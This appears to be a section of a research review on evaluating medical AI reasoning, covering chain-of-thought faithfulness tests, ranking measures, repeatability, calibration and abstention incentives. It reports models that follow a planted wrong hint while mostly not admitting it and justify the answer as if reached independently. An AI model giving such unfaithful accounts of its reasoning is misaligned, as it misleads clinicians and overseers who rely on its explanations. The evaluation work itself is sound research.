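*Faithful or Just Plausible?* by Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Blanking out a single reasoning step changed the answer only about 10% of the time. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points when steps were missing, so the paper is probably wrong to conclude that removing steps helped more often than it harmed. Its measure compares the share of right answers that became wrong with the share of wrong answers that became right, but ChatGPT-5 started with 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones. The published figures for ChatGPT-5 are consistent with it losing about 5% of its right answers and correcting about a third of its wrong ones, which is a net loss.

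The hint test gives stronger evidence of unfaithfulness. When the prompt named a wrong option as correct, the models chose it in 74% to 85% of cases, although they had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without a hint. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two models almost never did. Shorter answers probably do not explain the difference, because Claude was the model limited to 300 tokens per answer. The same problem could occur in a hospital if a referral letter suggests a wrong diagnosis and the model adopts it, then uses the patient's symptoms to justify the diagnosis as if it had reached it independently.

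*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* tested 14 models by altering both the questions and the reasoning. In one example, the evaluators changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form. Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same drug. This is a clearer failure than an unchanged answer alone, because the reasoning addresses the original question instead of the altered one.

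The paper's main measure, the share of edits that change neither the reasoning nor the answer, can produce misleading model rankings. Meditron-7B had the lowest, and therefore best, share at 26%, compared with an average of 73%. But it answered only 24% of questions correctly and changed 44% of its answers after edits that altered clinical evidence. It probably did well on this measure because its answers were unstable, not because it read the cases carefully. Rankings should therefore also show accuracy and the effect of harmless edits.

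Damaging the written reasoning typically left accuracy unchanged, and asking for step-by-step reasoning did not raise accuracy over asking for the answer directly. The model could still see the question when it continued from the damaged reasoning, so it could have solved the problem again. The questions may also explain these results, since damaging the written steps would matter little if the model could answer without them. Questions where step-by-step reasoning raises accuracy would provide a fairer test.

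Neither study compared models trained with and without a process reward. The closest evidence comes from the earlier experiment that replaced MedAgent-R1's retrieved passages. It suggests that a reward for grounding can make answers depend more on the evidence, but it did not test individual steps of an argument. Running the four-version test on models trained with and without a process reward would give more direct evidence.

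### Repeatability, calibration and abstention

An average score can also hide variation between runs. Suppose arm B gives a correct, soundly reasoned answer in 44% of attempts. It might succeed every time on 44% of cases and never on the others, or it might have a 44% chance on every case. In the second situation, it would succeed three times in a row on only about 9% of cases, and a doctor who asked again could get a different argument. Evaluators should therefore run each case several times and report the share of cases in which every run succeeds. REACT-AI will use three runs, but at a temperature of zero, which makes outputs less varied than most users will see.

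Repeatability is useful only if the repeated answer is good. The agent that Murphy and Saenz trained with too few high-risk examples seems to have developed a more consistent but still inadequate approach to high-risk cases, losing its occasional successes on them.

Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If arm B gives 90% confidence to every diagnosis and 74% are correct, it is overconfident by 16 points. The Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Arm B would score 0.218, or 0.192 if it stated 74% every time. But a model that always states 74% doesn't help a doctor decide which diagnoses to doubt, so evaluators should also check whether a model's confidence is higher when it is right.

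A model should sometimes decline to diagnose and ask for more information. The usual outcome reward discourages this. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn 0, even a guess with a 5% chance of success is worth making. If a wrong answer instead costs $c$ and abstaining still earns 0, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above

$$\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 4, a model maximises its expected score by answering only when its chance of being correct is above 80%. A process reward does not change this incentive unless its criteria give credit for recognising that the evidence is insufficient. The training results in earlier sections do not show whether process supervision improves calibration or abstention.

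MedR-Bench's results suggest that abstention needs its own test. DeepSeek-R1 diagnosed 89.8% of cases correctly with all the test results, but 71.8% when it could request them only once. Most of the models also made more false statements in their reasoning when results were missing. Qiu and colleagues required a diagnosis in both settings, so a model could not score better by abstaining. A better test would remove decisive findings from some cases, have clinicians confirm that a diagnosis is no longer justified, and count how often models in each arm request the missing information. It should also include complete cases, because otherwise a model that always requests another test would get a perfect score.
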